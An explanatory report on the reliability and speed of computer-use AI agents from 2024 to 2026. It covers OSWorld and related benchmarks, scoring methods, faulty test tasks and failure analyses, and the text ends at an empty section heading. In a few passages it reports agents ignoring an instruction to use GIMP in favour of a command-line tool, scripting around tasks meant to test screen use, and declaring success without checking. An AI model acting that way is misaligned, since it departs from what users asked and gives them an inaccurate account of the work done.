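# How quickly AI agents that operate graphical interfaces are improving in reliability and speed

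## How an AI agent operates a screen, and what was expected in 2024

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by viewing a screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes, scrolls or touches. It works through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons, menus and fields people use to operate software. Such agents are attractive because much office work runs through programs that were not built for automation, and an agent that can use a screen can in principle use all of them.

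Such an agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and images and writes text, and it chooses the actions. The harness is ordinary software that supplies screenshots to the model, carries out its actions, and manages its memory and limits. The model acts only by writing text, such as "left click at 512, 742", and the harness then moves the pointer there and presses the button.

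In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic gave outside developers access to its Claude models' ability to operate a screen. It admitted that the feature was slow and made many mistakes, and predicted that it would rapidly become faster, more reliable and easier to build with. The prediction is a useful starting point for measuring progress because Anthropic published scores and a list of failures alongside it.

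### The observe-and-act loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle. The developer's program, or harness, sends the model a task. The model replies with one or more actions, and the harness runs them in order, captures the updated screen and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for actions. A step is one round of this cycle, in which the agent observes the screen, decides and acts.

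To get from a screenshot to a click, the model has to do two things. It has to interpret the picture (this is an inbox, and the message from the supplier is third from the top), and it has to find the exact place on the screen where it should act, which researchers call grounding. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the research post that accompanied the launch, Claude did this by counting how many pixels across and down the cursor had to move, and training it to count accurately was critical.

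An agent can interpret a screen correctly and still fail at grounding, which means locating the right place to click. In *OSWorld*, the test used for Anthropic's starting scores, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 550 failed attempts, mostly by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4V. More than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, although the agents' plans were often detailed and correct.

Xie and colleagues also formalize the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and the computer moves to a new state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*. Partial observability causes trouble because a screenshot shows the window on top, but not the text further down the page, the spreadsheet behind the browser or any sign of whether the last save went through.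 The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches a cap on steps, which they set at 15.

### Where a small task can go wrong

Suppose someone asks an agent to copy an invoice total, 1,482.50, from an email into the "Amount" field of a web form and submit it. Without mistakes, this takes about six steps: open the email and read the figure, switch to the form, click the field, type the number, press Submit, and look at the confirmation.

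The agent first reads a screenshot, which the harness has often shrunk. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display, which becomes about 5 pixels wide when the harness reduces the screenshot to 1280×720. Small print in an email shrinks by the same factor, and an 8 can look like a 3.

In the reduced screenshot, every coordinate is a third of its true value, so a target shown at (400, 200) is at (1200, 600) on the actual screen. If the developer forgets to multiply the model's coordinates by three, every click misses in the same direction. Even with correct scaling, the model may click the neighboring "Tax" box because it looks like the intended field.

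Typing makes a misclick worse because the text goes wherever the last click put the cursor. A number can end up in the tax box, for example, with no error message, and everything afterwards looks normal. More visible mistakes waste time instead. Xie and colleagues describe agents that kept misclicking as they tried to adjust until they ran out of steps, and others that accidentally opened an unrelated program or pop-up and could not get back.

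The screen can also change while the model is thinking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor test, distinguishes two kinds of change. In the first, the display changes between observation and action, as when a pop-up drifts across the page. In the second, the task changes. For example, a supplier sends a second email with a corrected total, and an agent that doesn't check the inbox again submits the old total.

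Finally, the agent has to check whether its action worked. After it clicks Submit, the form may ask for a missing date, and the agent may report success anyway. Anthropic's launch-period developer documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, warned that Claude sometimes assumed an action had worked without checking, and suggested instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after every step.

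Following that advice slows the agent down, because every step takes time. The harness captures and sends the image, the model reads it and reasons, the harness acts, and the program needs a moment to respond. More reasoning per action means a longer wait. The harness in *OSWorld 2.0* waits three seconds after each action for the program to respond, so six actions would include 18 seconds of waiting in addition to the model's own time.

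One remedy is to batch actions, so that the model takes several in one step without looking at the screen between them. For the form, the model could click the field, type the number and ask for a screenshot in a single reply. This is faster, but it gives the model fewer chances to notice a mistake. Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, tells developers to halt a batch as soon as one action fails. But the harness doesn't register a click in the wrong box as a failure, so the typing goes ahead.

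### Screenshots, accessibility trees and code

Some software also provides an accessibility tree, a text description of the controls on the screen, which screen readers for blind people use. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, each item in the tree can have a name, a description, a role such as button or link, and a state such as checked or unchecked. An agent that reads the tree can find, for example, a text field named "Amount" and its position, so it has much less need to interpret pixels.

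In early 2024, Xie and colleagues found that adding the accessibility tree to screenshots raised GPT-4V's task success rate from 5.26% to 12.17% but lowered that of Google's Gemini-ProV from 5.80% to 3.48%. The raw trees ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and even after heavy filtering they took up to about 6,000 tokens in 90% of observations.

The bigger difficulty is that the quality of a tree depends on how carefully the program's developers built it. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), a study of app-screen collections, finds that about 43% of the elements needing a description in its newer collection have none. For input controls, which a form-filling agent needs, the figure is 73%. Both figures are upper bounds, since the method cannot tell a decorative image from a meaningful one. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that some controls in the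 System Settings program on Apple's macOS have no tree at all, and *Tactile* (2026) adds that entries can be wrong or out of date. An agent meant to work everywhere therefore has to be able to work from screenshots. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) used screenshots alone in its main experiments because every platform it tested can supply them.

An agent may not need to click at all. Many programs offer an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send them requests directly. If the mailbox and the form each had an API, a short script could fetch the invoice total and file it without using the cursor. Where no API exists, a script can sometimes edit the underlying files or work on the structure of a web page. In its guide, OpenAI recommends a harness that runs code for jobs with loops and conditions, and says it can improve speed.

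Many agents now combine screen control with a command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives its agent a mouse, a keyboard and a command line on the same machine. This makes scores harder to interpret, because completing a task by writing a script is little evidence of how well an agent handles a screen. Xie and colleagues found that an agent asked to cut a video clip using the image editor GIMP ignored the instruction and used a command-line tool instead.

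### What the scores count

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes. Most tests judge completion by the state in which the agent leaves the computer. Shen and colleagues write this rule as *R(τ) = g(s<sub>T</sub>)*, so the result of a run *τ* depends only on a checking function *g* applied to the final state *s<sub>T</sub>*. For the invoice, a script would check the form's database for 1,482.50 in the right place. The result would be the same whether the agent took six steps or sixty, provided it stayed within its limit. Final-state checks also catch work that only looks finished, such as a document that appears correct on the screen while the exported file is wrong.

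Longer tasks have several checks, which can be scored in two ways. Binary completion, also called the strict score, is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of a task's checks that pass. Suppose the invoice task has four checks, for the right amount, the right field, the right supplier and a submitted form. An agent that does everything except press Submit earns a partial score of 75% and a strict score of zero. An agent that passes nine out of ten checks on every task in a test has a partial score of 90% and a strict score of zero.

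Researchers have a fair reason to want the partial score because, as *OSWorld 2.0* points out, pass/fail marking treats an agent that made no progress the same as one that missed a final verification. The strict score is usually more useful to an employer, because an invoice that isn't submitted won't be paid even if the agent completed every earlier step.

The human reference is the success rate or time of people given the same tasks. Xie and colleagues used computer science students who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or the programs, so an agent that matches their success rate has reached the level of a capable newcomer rather than a practised worker. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. They completed 84.91% of the tasks that took people under a minute, but only 49.57% of those that took more than three minutes.

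### Anthropic's starting point

Anthropic released its computer use feature as a public beta on 22 October 2024, together with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Anthropic had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

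On OSWorld, the model completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone. The next-best system in that category scored 7.7% according to the research post and 7.8% according to the announcement. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the release breaks the result down by type of program and includes a run with a higher step limit.

| Type of task | Claude, up to 15 steps | Claude, up to 50 steps | Human reference |
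|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| Browser, email, media player | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Code and image editors | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Several programs together | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

Claude's scores varied widely by type of task. It did best on operating-system tasks, where Xie and colleagues had already seen agents do relatively well because much of the work suits a command line. It did worst on tasks that required clicking around spreadsheets and documents or moving between programs. The apparent drop in the operating-system row is probably noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the shorter run is 34.3% to 74.1%. The overall rise to 22.0% looks more reliable, but Anthropic had also tuned the prompt for the longer run, so the rise cannot be attributed to the extra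 steps alone.

Anthropic acknowledged several limits in Claude's computer use. Its research post listed dragging and zooming among everyday actions that the model could not yet attempt, while its announcement said only that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. The documentation added that Claude might fail to scroll to the bottom of a page and that its mouse clicks in spreadsheets were unreliable, and suggested that developers try keyboard shortcuts instead. It also warned that Claude might be too slow compared with a person using a computer, and recommended tasks where speed did not matter, such as gathering background information or testing software.

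Claude saw the screen as a series of still images, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it missed anything that appeared and vanished between two of them. In the invoice task, that could be a red "invalid amount" warning that fades after two seconds. The same post describes errors from the recording of the launch demonstrations. Claude once accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

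Building with the feature also took some skill. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) that Anthropic did not host a machine for the model to work on. Developers needed an isolated virtual computer, code to carry out each kind of click and keystroke, a loop connecting these to the model, and a way for users to start it. Anthropic supplied a ready-made example containing all of these, but developers still had to be comfortable running it.

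The research post ends by predicting that computer use will rapidly become faster, more reliable and more useful, and that people with less software-development experience will find it much easier to implement. The announcement mentioned rapid improvement in the coming months, but neither post gave a figure or a deadline, so anyone testing the forecast has to choose their own measures.

Speed is how long an agent takes to finish a whole task compared with a person, including the steps it spends repairing its own mistakes. A rising success rate on short tasks is not enough to show reliability. Agents must also pass the harder test of completing long tasks by the strict score, and of doing so again when someone repeats the request. The expectation about implementation concerns the people who build agents, so the relevant evidence is how many of the parts needed in 2024 a developer must still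 assemble, and whether people who could not have assembled them then are building working agents now.

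## Two years of scores on short desktop tasks

The best record of progress comes from OSWorld, the test behind Anthropic's 14.9%. Its 369 tasks run on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Each task starts from a prepared setup, such as one with a spreadsheet open, and a script checks the final state. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and sometimes fail to load, so Xie and colleagues let testers skip them, and most scores cover the other 361. In April 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for humans.

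Most of the tasks are short, with a median of six actions, according to a review of the whole set by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In one six-action task, an image is open in GIMP and the agent must turn the background green without touching the object in front. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions. One of these takes 104 actions and involves marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet. About 8% of tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes by saying so. A high score therefore means that an agent can handle small jobs such as adding page numbers or exporting a spreadsheet, which are usually part of a larger piece of work.

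### The repair of July 2025

OSWorld became less reliable as a test after its release. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the test, describes how about ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reported problems. Shopping sites had begun to block automated visitors, and speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task required. Another task required the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it was already unavailable. Some checking scripts rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the right result in an unexpected form. The speed of the tester's computer also affected scores, because some set-up scripts started typing before the program had finished loading.

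The repaired test, OSWorld-Verified, came out on 28 July 2025. XLANG Lab also began running submitted agents itself, on rented cloud machines with uniform settings. The lab says it mostly corrected the checking scripts and changed task descriptions only where it had to, to keep scores comparable. But Epoch AI found that the July release changed most of the instructions and that XLANG Lab had since altered another 10%. Scores from before and after July 2025 therefore come from somewhat different tests.

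The human reference score of 72.36% comes from the original study, and XLANG Lab kept using it for the repaired version. People would probably score a little higher on that version, since some of their failures must have come from faulty tasks. An agent that scores just above 72.36% may therefore still fall short of human performance on it.

### The scores by date

XLANG Lab records its own runs in a public workbook, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces as of 7 August 2026. The table below covers single models working without a special channel for running code, except for the April 2024 entry, which is the best result from the original study. The 2024 entries use the original test. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is Anthropic's own, as listed by R&D World (2026).

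| Date of result | Model | Step limit | Success rate | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 15 | 12.2% | 0.14 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 50 | 22.0% | 0.28 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-using agent | 50 | 31.3% | 0.46 |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% | 0.78 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% | 1.7 |
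| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% | 2.6 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 83.4% | 5.0 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% | 6.1 |

OpenAI launched its agent in January 2025, so the July figure comes from re-running a six-month-old model on the repaired test. XLANG Lab measured it at 26.0% to 31.3%, depending on the step limit. The 86.0% for Fable 5 comes from one run but is well supported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports an average of 85.0% over five runs for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

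Agents overtook the human reference between December 2025 and April 2026, depending on what counts as an agent. A composite system called Agent S3 reached 72.6% in December 2025, but it could write code, and it made ten attempts at each task and kept one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was the first single model to pass the human reference, with a reported 75%, according to the website Future Humanism, which puts GPT-5.2 at 47.3% only months earlier. In XLANG Lab's own runs, the first single models to pass it without code or repeated attempts were Holo3, from the French company H Company, with 80.4%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 73.1%, both dated 20 April 2026.

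Composite systems wrap one or more models in extra software for planning, checking or writing code. The best of them, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2% in July 2026, and no score in the August workbook is higher.

Short-task scores become scarcer after that and stop just before the strongest models of the autumn, because the leading developers moved to the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Fortune (2026) covered the debut of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a row for OSWorld 2.0 but none for OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's launch figures for Claude Fable 5.1, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, also use OSWorld 2.0 for computer use.

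### Measuring pace near the ceiling

Between July 2025 and August 2026, the best score by a single model in XLANG Lab's runs rose from 43.9% to 86.0%, a gain of 42 percentage points. A gain that large cannot be repeated, since only 14 points remain. Near the top of the scale, percentage points also understate the benefit to users. An agent that improves from 86% to 93% gains only seven points but halves the number of failed tasks that someone has to find and redo.

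One alternative is to track the failure rate, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the success rate. Another is to track the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), or the number of successes per failure. At a success rate of 86%, the odds are 0.86/0.14, or about six to one. Odds are convenient for a series that starts low and ends high because they grow without limit as *p* approaches 100%.

| Period | Success rate | Points gained per month | Time for failures to halve | Time for odds to double |
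|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | 43.9% to 62.9% | 6.1 | 5.2 months | 2.8 months |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 62.9% to 72.1% | 2.2 | 10.2 months | 6.9 months |
| March to August 2026 | 72.1% to 86.0% | 2.9 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Whole period | 43.9% to 86.0% | 3.5 | 6.1 months | 4.1 months |

Between March and August 2026, scores rose less than half as fast in percentage points as they had the previous summer, but failures fell slightly faster proportionally. The odds of success grew somewhat more slowly than in the first period and much faster than in the second. The figures for individual periods are rough because they rest on single runs and on the dates when XLANG Lab happened to test each model. Over the whole year, failures fell by a factor of four and the odds of success rose almost eightfold, with no clear sign of a slowdown.

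The choice of measure also affects comparisons between systems. In summer 2025 the best composite system, CoACT-1, led the best single model by 17 points (60.8% to 43.9%). A year later the lead was four points. Composite systems had lost most of their advantage in percentage points, but their advantage in the odds of success had shrunk only from a factor of 2.0 to a factor of 1.5.

All of this assumes that the remaining failures are the agent's fault. Fable 5 failed about 50 of the 361 tasks, so a few dozen faulty tasks would badly distort that count.

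### Shortcuts, faulty tasks and wrong verdicts

In Epoch AI's audit, one reviewer classified every task and another checked a random sample. The best score was almost 70% when they wrote it, so the audit predates the 2026 results, but most of its findings are about the tasks themselves.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In one, the agent has to use the command line to force a frozen program to quit. In another 30%, a short script can replace much of the intended clicking, for example when the agent has to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Separating out the agents that have a code channel doesn't fully remove scripting from the results. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such channel, install spreadsheet-editing packages and use them to extract contact details into a table.

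In the worst case allowed by the audit's percentages, an agent passes all of the 45% of tasks where code can do much of the work. To reach 86% overall, it must still pass 41 of the other 55 tasks in every hundred, or about 75% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 could have scored its 43.9% in July 2025 without passing any of the other tasks. Shortcuts could therefore in principle explain the scores of mid-2025, but not those of August 2026, which require skill with the screen.

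Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks contain serious errors. In one, the stored answer to a price calculation is wrong. In another, the agent has to find rental cars for two given dates, and the script fails it unless both times are set to noon, a requirement missing from the instruction. Errors can also help the agent. When a user asks to zoom out a little, the script accepts any lower zoom level, even a useless 10%. This is why a system can score 90.2% even though about a tenth of the tasks are faulty. About another 10% of the tasks depend on live websites and can become harder or impossible even if the test stays the same.

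Many of the other instructions are merely vague. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this task was fair. An assistant needs to guess well at what people mean, but that is a separate skill from operating a program.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often such faults change a verdict. They rechecked 150 runs that five tests had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and two groups of people then independently judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The recorded verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). For OSWorld, it was wrong in 10 of 57 runs (17.5%). In eight of those, the script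 had rejected a valid solution, and the other two involved a battery-percentage task on a virtual machine that had no battery.

If the same share applied to Fable 5's failures, its true success rate would be about 88.5% instead of 86.0%. The share is probably higher for a strong agent, because it has fewer genuine failures but still faces the same faulty tasks. But Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so we can't tell from their work how many recorded successes were undeserved, and the net error could go either way.

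### One model, several scores

The software around a model can move its score by more than a year's worth of faulty verdicts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the workbook inside four different harnesses, all with a limit of 100 steps:

| Harness | Developer | Can write code | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3, one attempt per task | Simular | Yes | 66.0% |
| Screen Agent | UiPath | No | 67.1% |
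| HIPPO Agent | Lenovo | Yes | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | UCSC VLAA Lab | Yes | 76.3% |

Two of these scores are below the human reference and two are above. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a similar spread. XLANG Lab measured the model at 72.1%, while the company Pointer got 81.5% with an agent that could also write code. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists Sonnet 4.6 at 78.4%, level with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With XLANG Lab's figure, Google's model would have been about six points ahead. Rankings that mix figures from different testers are unreliable when the scores are this close.

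The step limit also strongly affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks in at most 15 steps, 58.1% in 50 and 62.9% in 100. Its predecessor from October 2024 scored 14.9% with 15 steps. That is 48 points below Sonnet 4.5's 100-step score, but 20 of those points come from the longer limit. Older agents often could not use the extra steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 35.8% with 50 steps and 35.6% with 100.

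In 2026, Anthropic found a bug in its test harness's zoom tool that affected batched actions. It fixed the bug, raised the cap on the model's output from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn, and re-tested an existing model, Claude Mythos Preview. It concluded that the score it had been reporting was too low. R&D World gives the model 85.4%, slightly more than its successor's 85.0%. Part of the apparent progress in Anthropic's published scores around that time therefore came from better measurement.

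The overall trend still holds. With the same tester and 100-step limit, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% and Fable 5 scored 86.0%, a difference about four times the spread among the Opus 4.5 harnesses. But a lead of three or four points over a rival means little. Three points is about 11 tasks, and Holo3's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over only two runs.

### Clicking is no longer the main weakness

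Most of the failures that Xie and colleagues examined in early 2024 involved inaccurate clicks. By contrast, when Dong and colleagues traced each of 122 genuine failures to the earliest mistake that caused it, only nine, about 7%, came from picking the wrong place or control. Execution errors accounted for 13.9% and poor planning for 35.2%. The largest single category, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

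The comparison with 2024 is loose because Xie and colleagues counted any attempt that included a bad click, while Dong and colleagues allowed only one cause per failure. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately about causes. Still, tests of smaller models suggest the same conclusion. *CANDID* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B, both small enough to run locally, on OSWorld with three step limits and three memory lengths. In nearly every combination, the most common failures were repeating actions in a loop and announcing success too early.

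*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about clicks. The researchers, at the chip company Nvidia, built 305 tasks and divided them into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent must complete in order. The tasks use 31 programs, compared with 13 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. People labeled more than 67,000 aspects of individual steps, and the researchers used those labels to select an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge scored the agents by marking whether each step moved its subgoal forward, so the results show which kinds of action tend to be wasted.

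| Model | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Click steps that made progress | Drag or pointer-movement steps that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 72.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 82.7% | 51.6% |
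| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 38.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% |

An agent's click can land where it aimed and still make no progress, for example if it chose the wrong menu. Wang and colleagues read the runs and found that the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely missed their targets, while MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, often did. In one run it tried to close a window and missed the button. The same model scores 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, above the human reference, so a model can score well on familiar tasks and still have poor basic control.

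Dragging remains harder than clicking for every model in the table. In October 2024 Anthropic said its model could not yet attempt it. With Opus 4.7, 41.0% of drag and movement steps made progress, and with Opus 4.8, 74.3% did. The increase suggested to the researchers that Anthropic had deliberately trained for these actions, but the share of completed tasks rose by only one point. Qwen 3.8 27B clicks almost as effectively as GPT-5.6 Sol but finishes fewer than half as many tasks. Good pointer control is necessary for this work, but above a certain level it no longer determines whether a model completes a task.

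Strong models do waste steps. Opus 5 once spent 59 on actions unrelated to its goal. When a subgoal was impossible, it stopped after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8.

The judge's errors limit how precisely these figures can be read. It matched people's decisions on whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% that human reviewers managed. It was much worse at deciding whether a single step made progress, scoring 74.7 on a combined measure of accuracy where people scored 94.1, and the click and drag columns depend on that decision. A gap as large as the one between 40% and 90% is safe to interpret, but one as small as the gap between 87% and 92% probably isn't.

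### Grounding scores on ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding alone. The model receives an instruction and a high-resolution screenshot of professional software, such as a design or programming tool, and has to point to the right element. Its 1,581 instructions cover 23 programs, and the average target fills less than 0.1% of the screen.

Scores have risen steeply here too. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results, starting with 31.0% for an early open model, OS-Atlas-7B. OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, both without tools. Misses fell by more than two thirds from one flagship model to the next. *GroundAnything* (2026), a study of a faster grounding method, reports a similar score for Astra, 93.17%.

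Much of the difficulty lies in seeing small things, and a harness can help with that. The results for OS-Atlas-7B in the same collection range from 31.0% to 49.7%, depending on how the surrounding software zooms in and narrows the search. Anthropic's figures show the same effect in a much stronger model:

| Model | Longest image side | Without tools | With tools, including cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
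| Claude Mythos Preview | 1,568 pixels | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2,576 pixels | 87.3% | 90.7% |

Without tools, the newer model scores eight points higher than the older one. When both can crop and enlarge parts of the image, the older model scores slightly higher. Sharper input images therefore probably explain much of the eight-point gain, and a better ability to locate things in the image may explain little of it.

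The targets in this test are unusually small, and a working agent can look again after a miss, so a miss rate of 7% doesn't mean that an agent misses 7% of its clicks. A second look helps less if the errors are systematic, as they are in some models. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) divided the screen into a grid of 40 by 40 positions and identified the 20% where the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct performed worst. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model was less accurate inside those zones for every type of element, operating system and group of programs. If a button is in one of those zones, trying again from the same view may well fail.

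### Web and phone tests

Short web tasks have no series of scores as consistent as OSWorld's. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?*, a 2025 survey of the field, says that almost none of the published numbers can be compared, and much of this is due to how the tests work. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites that the tester hosts, so the pages stay the same. Depending on the task, it checks the agent's answer, the page it ends on or the state of the site (*Work Agents*, 2026). Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, which is closer to actual use, but the sites change, so an agent tested in March may face a different task from one tested in September.

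Re-judging web results can change scores considerably. Of the 23 WebArena failures that Dong and colleagues reviewed, five (21.7%) were correct answers that the checker had rejected. In one case, the checker failed an agent that had correctly listed the posts recommending a single book. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, five of 23 failures happened because a search engine was down or a site required proof that the visitor was human. WorkArena, which checks records inside a business program, had no wrong verdicts among 24. These rates are imprecise because there were so few runs per test, but they suggest that verdicts are most reliable when the tester controls the site and the answer is a database entry.

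The same audit included no phone tests. In AndroidWorld, the best-known of these, agents carry out tasks in Android apps. A phone's small screen shows less at once, and its operating system handles more of the movement between apps, so desktop scores don't necessarily carry over to phones. Even on desktops, MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but completed 10.1% of the tasks on unfamiliar versions of Linux.

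## Long workflows and less familiar platforms, where agents still fail

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so even a score of 86% doesn't show whether an agent could take over an afternoon's work. On 26 June 2026 XLANG Lab announced a successor, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, roughly 48 times the median for the original, and almost 70% take more than an hour. These times are approximate, because two annotators recorded each task's time only as a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and the lab used the midpoints.

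The workflows include reviewing purchase orders, applying for a visa, editing a video and rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. Companies rarely publish their real procedures, so trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own work. To keep conditions stable, the lab hosts 31 imitation websites for services such as email, banking and team chat.

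The tasks are hard for reasons besides their length. In 43 of the 108 tasks, the instruction leaves out a fact the agent needs, and the agent has to work out where to find it, for example in an earlier form. In ten, new emails or chat messages change the requirements while the agent is working. In six, the agent should notice that something is missing or wrong and ask the user, who is simulated by an AI model with a fixed set of facts.

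Tasks average about 27 checks each. Scripts run most of them, and an AI judge answers yes-or-no questions about the rest, such as whether an edited image meets a requirement. Its answers determine 11.5% of the total score, and it agreed with people on 98.5% of decisions in a trial. Two people worked through every task before release, which shows that the tasks can be done but not how often an ordinary office worker would pass every check.

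### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended a conference in San Diego and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the agent to claim back the costs. The receipts are in the user's mailbox, the agent can confirm the charges in the bank account, and the employer's reimbursement guidelines are open on the screen. The user doesn't give their employee number or cost center, but mentions an earlier report that contains them. A new email can change the claim partway through, and the agent needs to ask the user about one inconsistency in the evidence.

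*OSWorld 2.0* follows one agent through the task. At step 9 the agent finds the account codes in the guidelines, such as 10120 for conference airfare, and then opens the receipts. One, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 in service fees, $247.38 in taxes and a total of $2,353.99, which is the figure to claim. At step 139 the agent opens the old report to get the employee number. At step 249 it filters the bank statement by "Travel" and matches two flights and two stays to their receipts. It then writes a short program to assemble three supporting documents, fills in five expense lines and submits the claim at step 492.

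The result earned a partial score of 0.76 but counts as a failure under strict scoring. The agent made small errors in the location used for daily allowances and left a few images out of the attachments. The researchers attributed these mistakes to the difficulty of following exact policy rules over about 490 steps.

### The first results

The best agent in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.8, running at its highest reasoning effort and with batched actions. It finished 20.6% of the workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%. Without batching, it finished 18.5%, although the same model completes about 83% of the tasks in the original test. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of the workflows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.3%, and the best open-weight models 4.6%. Each agent was limited to 500 steps.

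Completion fell as the tasks got longer. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the strict scores for four models, of which these are the three strongest:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
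| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Seventeen tasks is a small sample. An agent that could finish 15% of such tasks would fail all 17 about one time in 16, so the longest workflows may be very hard rather than impossible. Even on tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes (top row), the best of these models finished only about a quarter.

A higher step limit helps some agents, but the gains level off. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 finishes 13% of the tasks whether it has 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, rises from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.0% at 300, then gains less than a percentage point at 500.

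### What goes wrong

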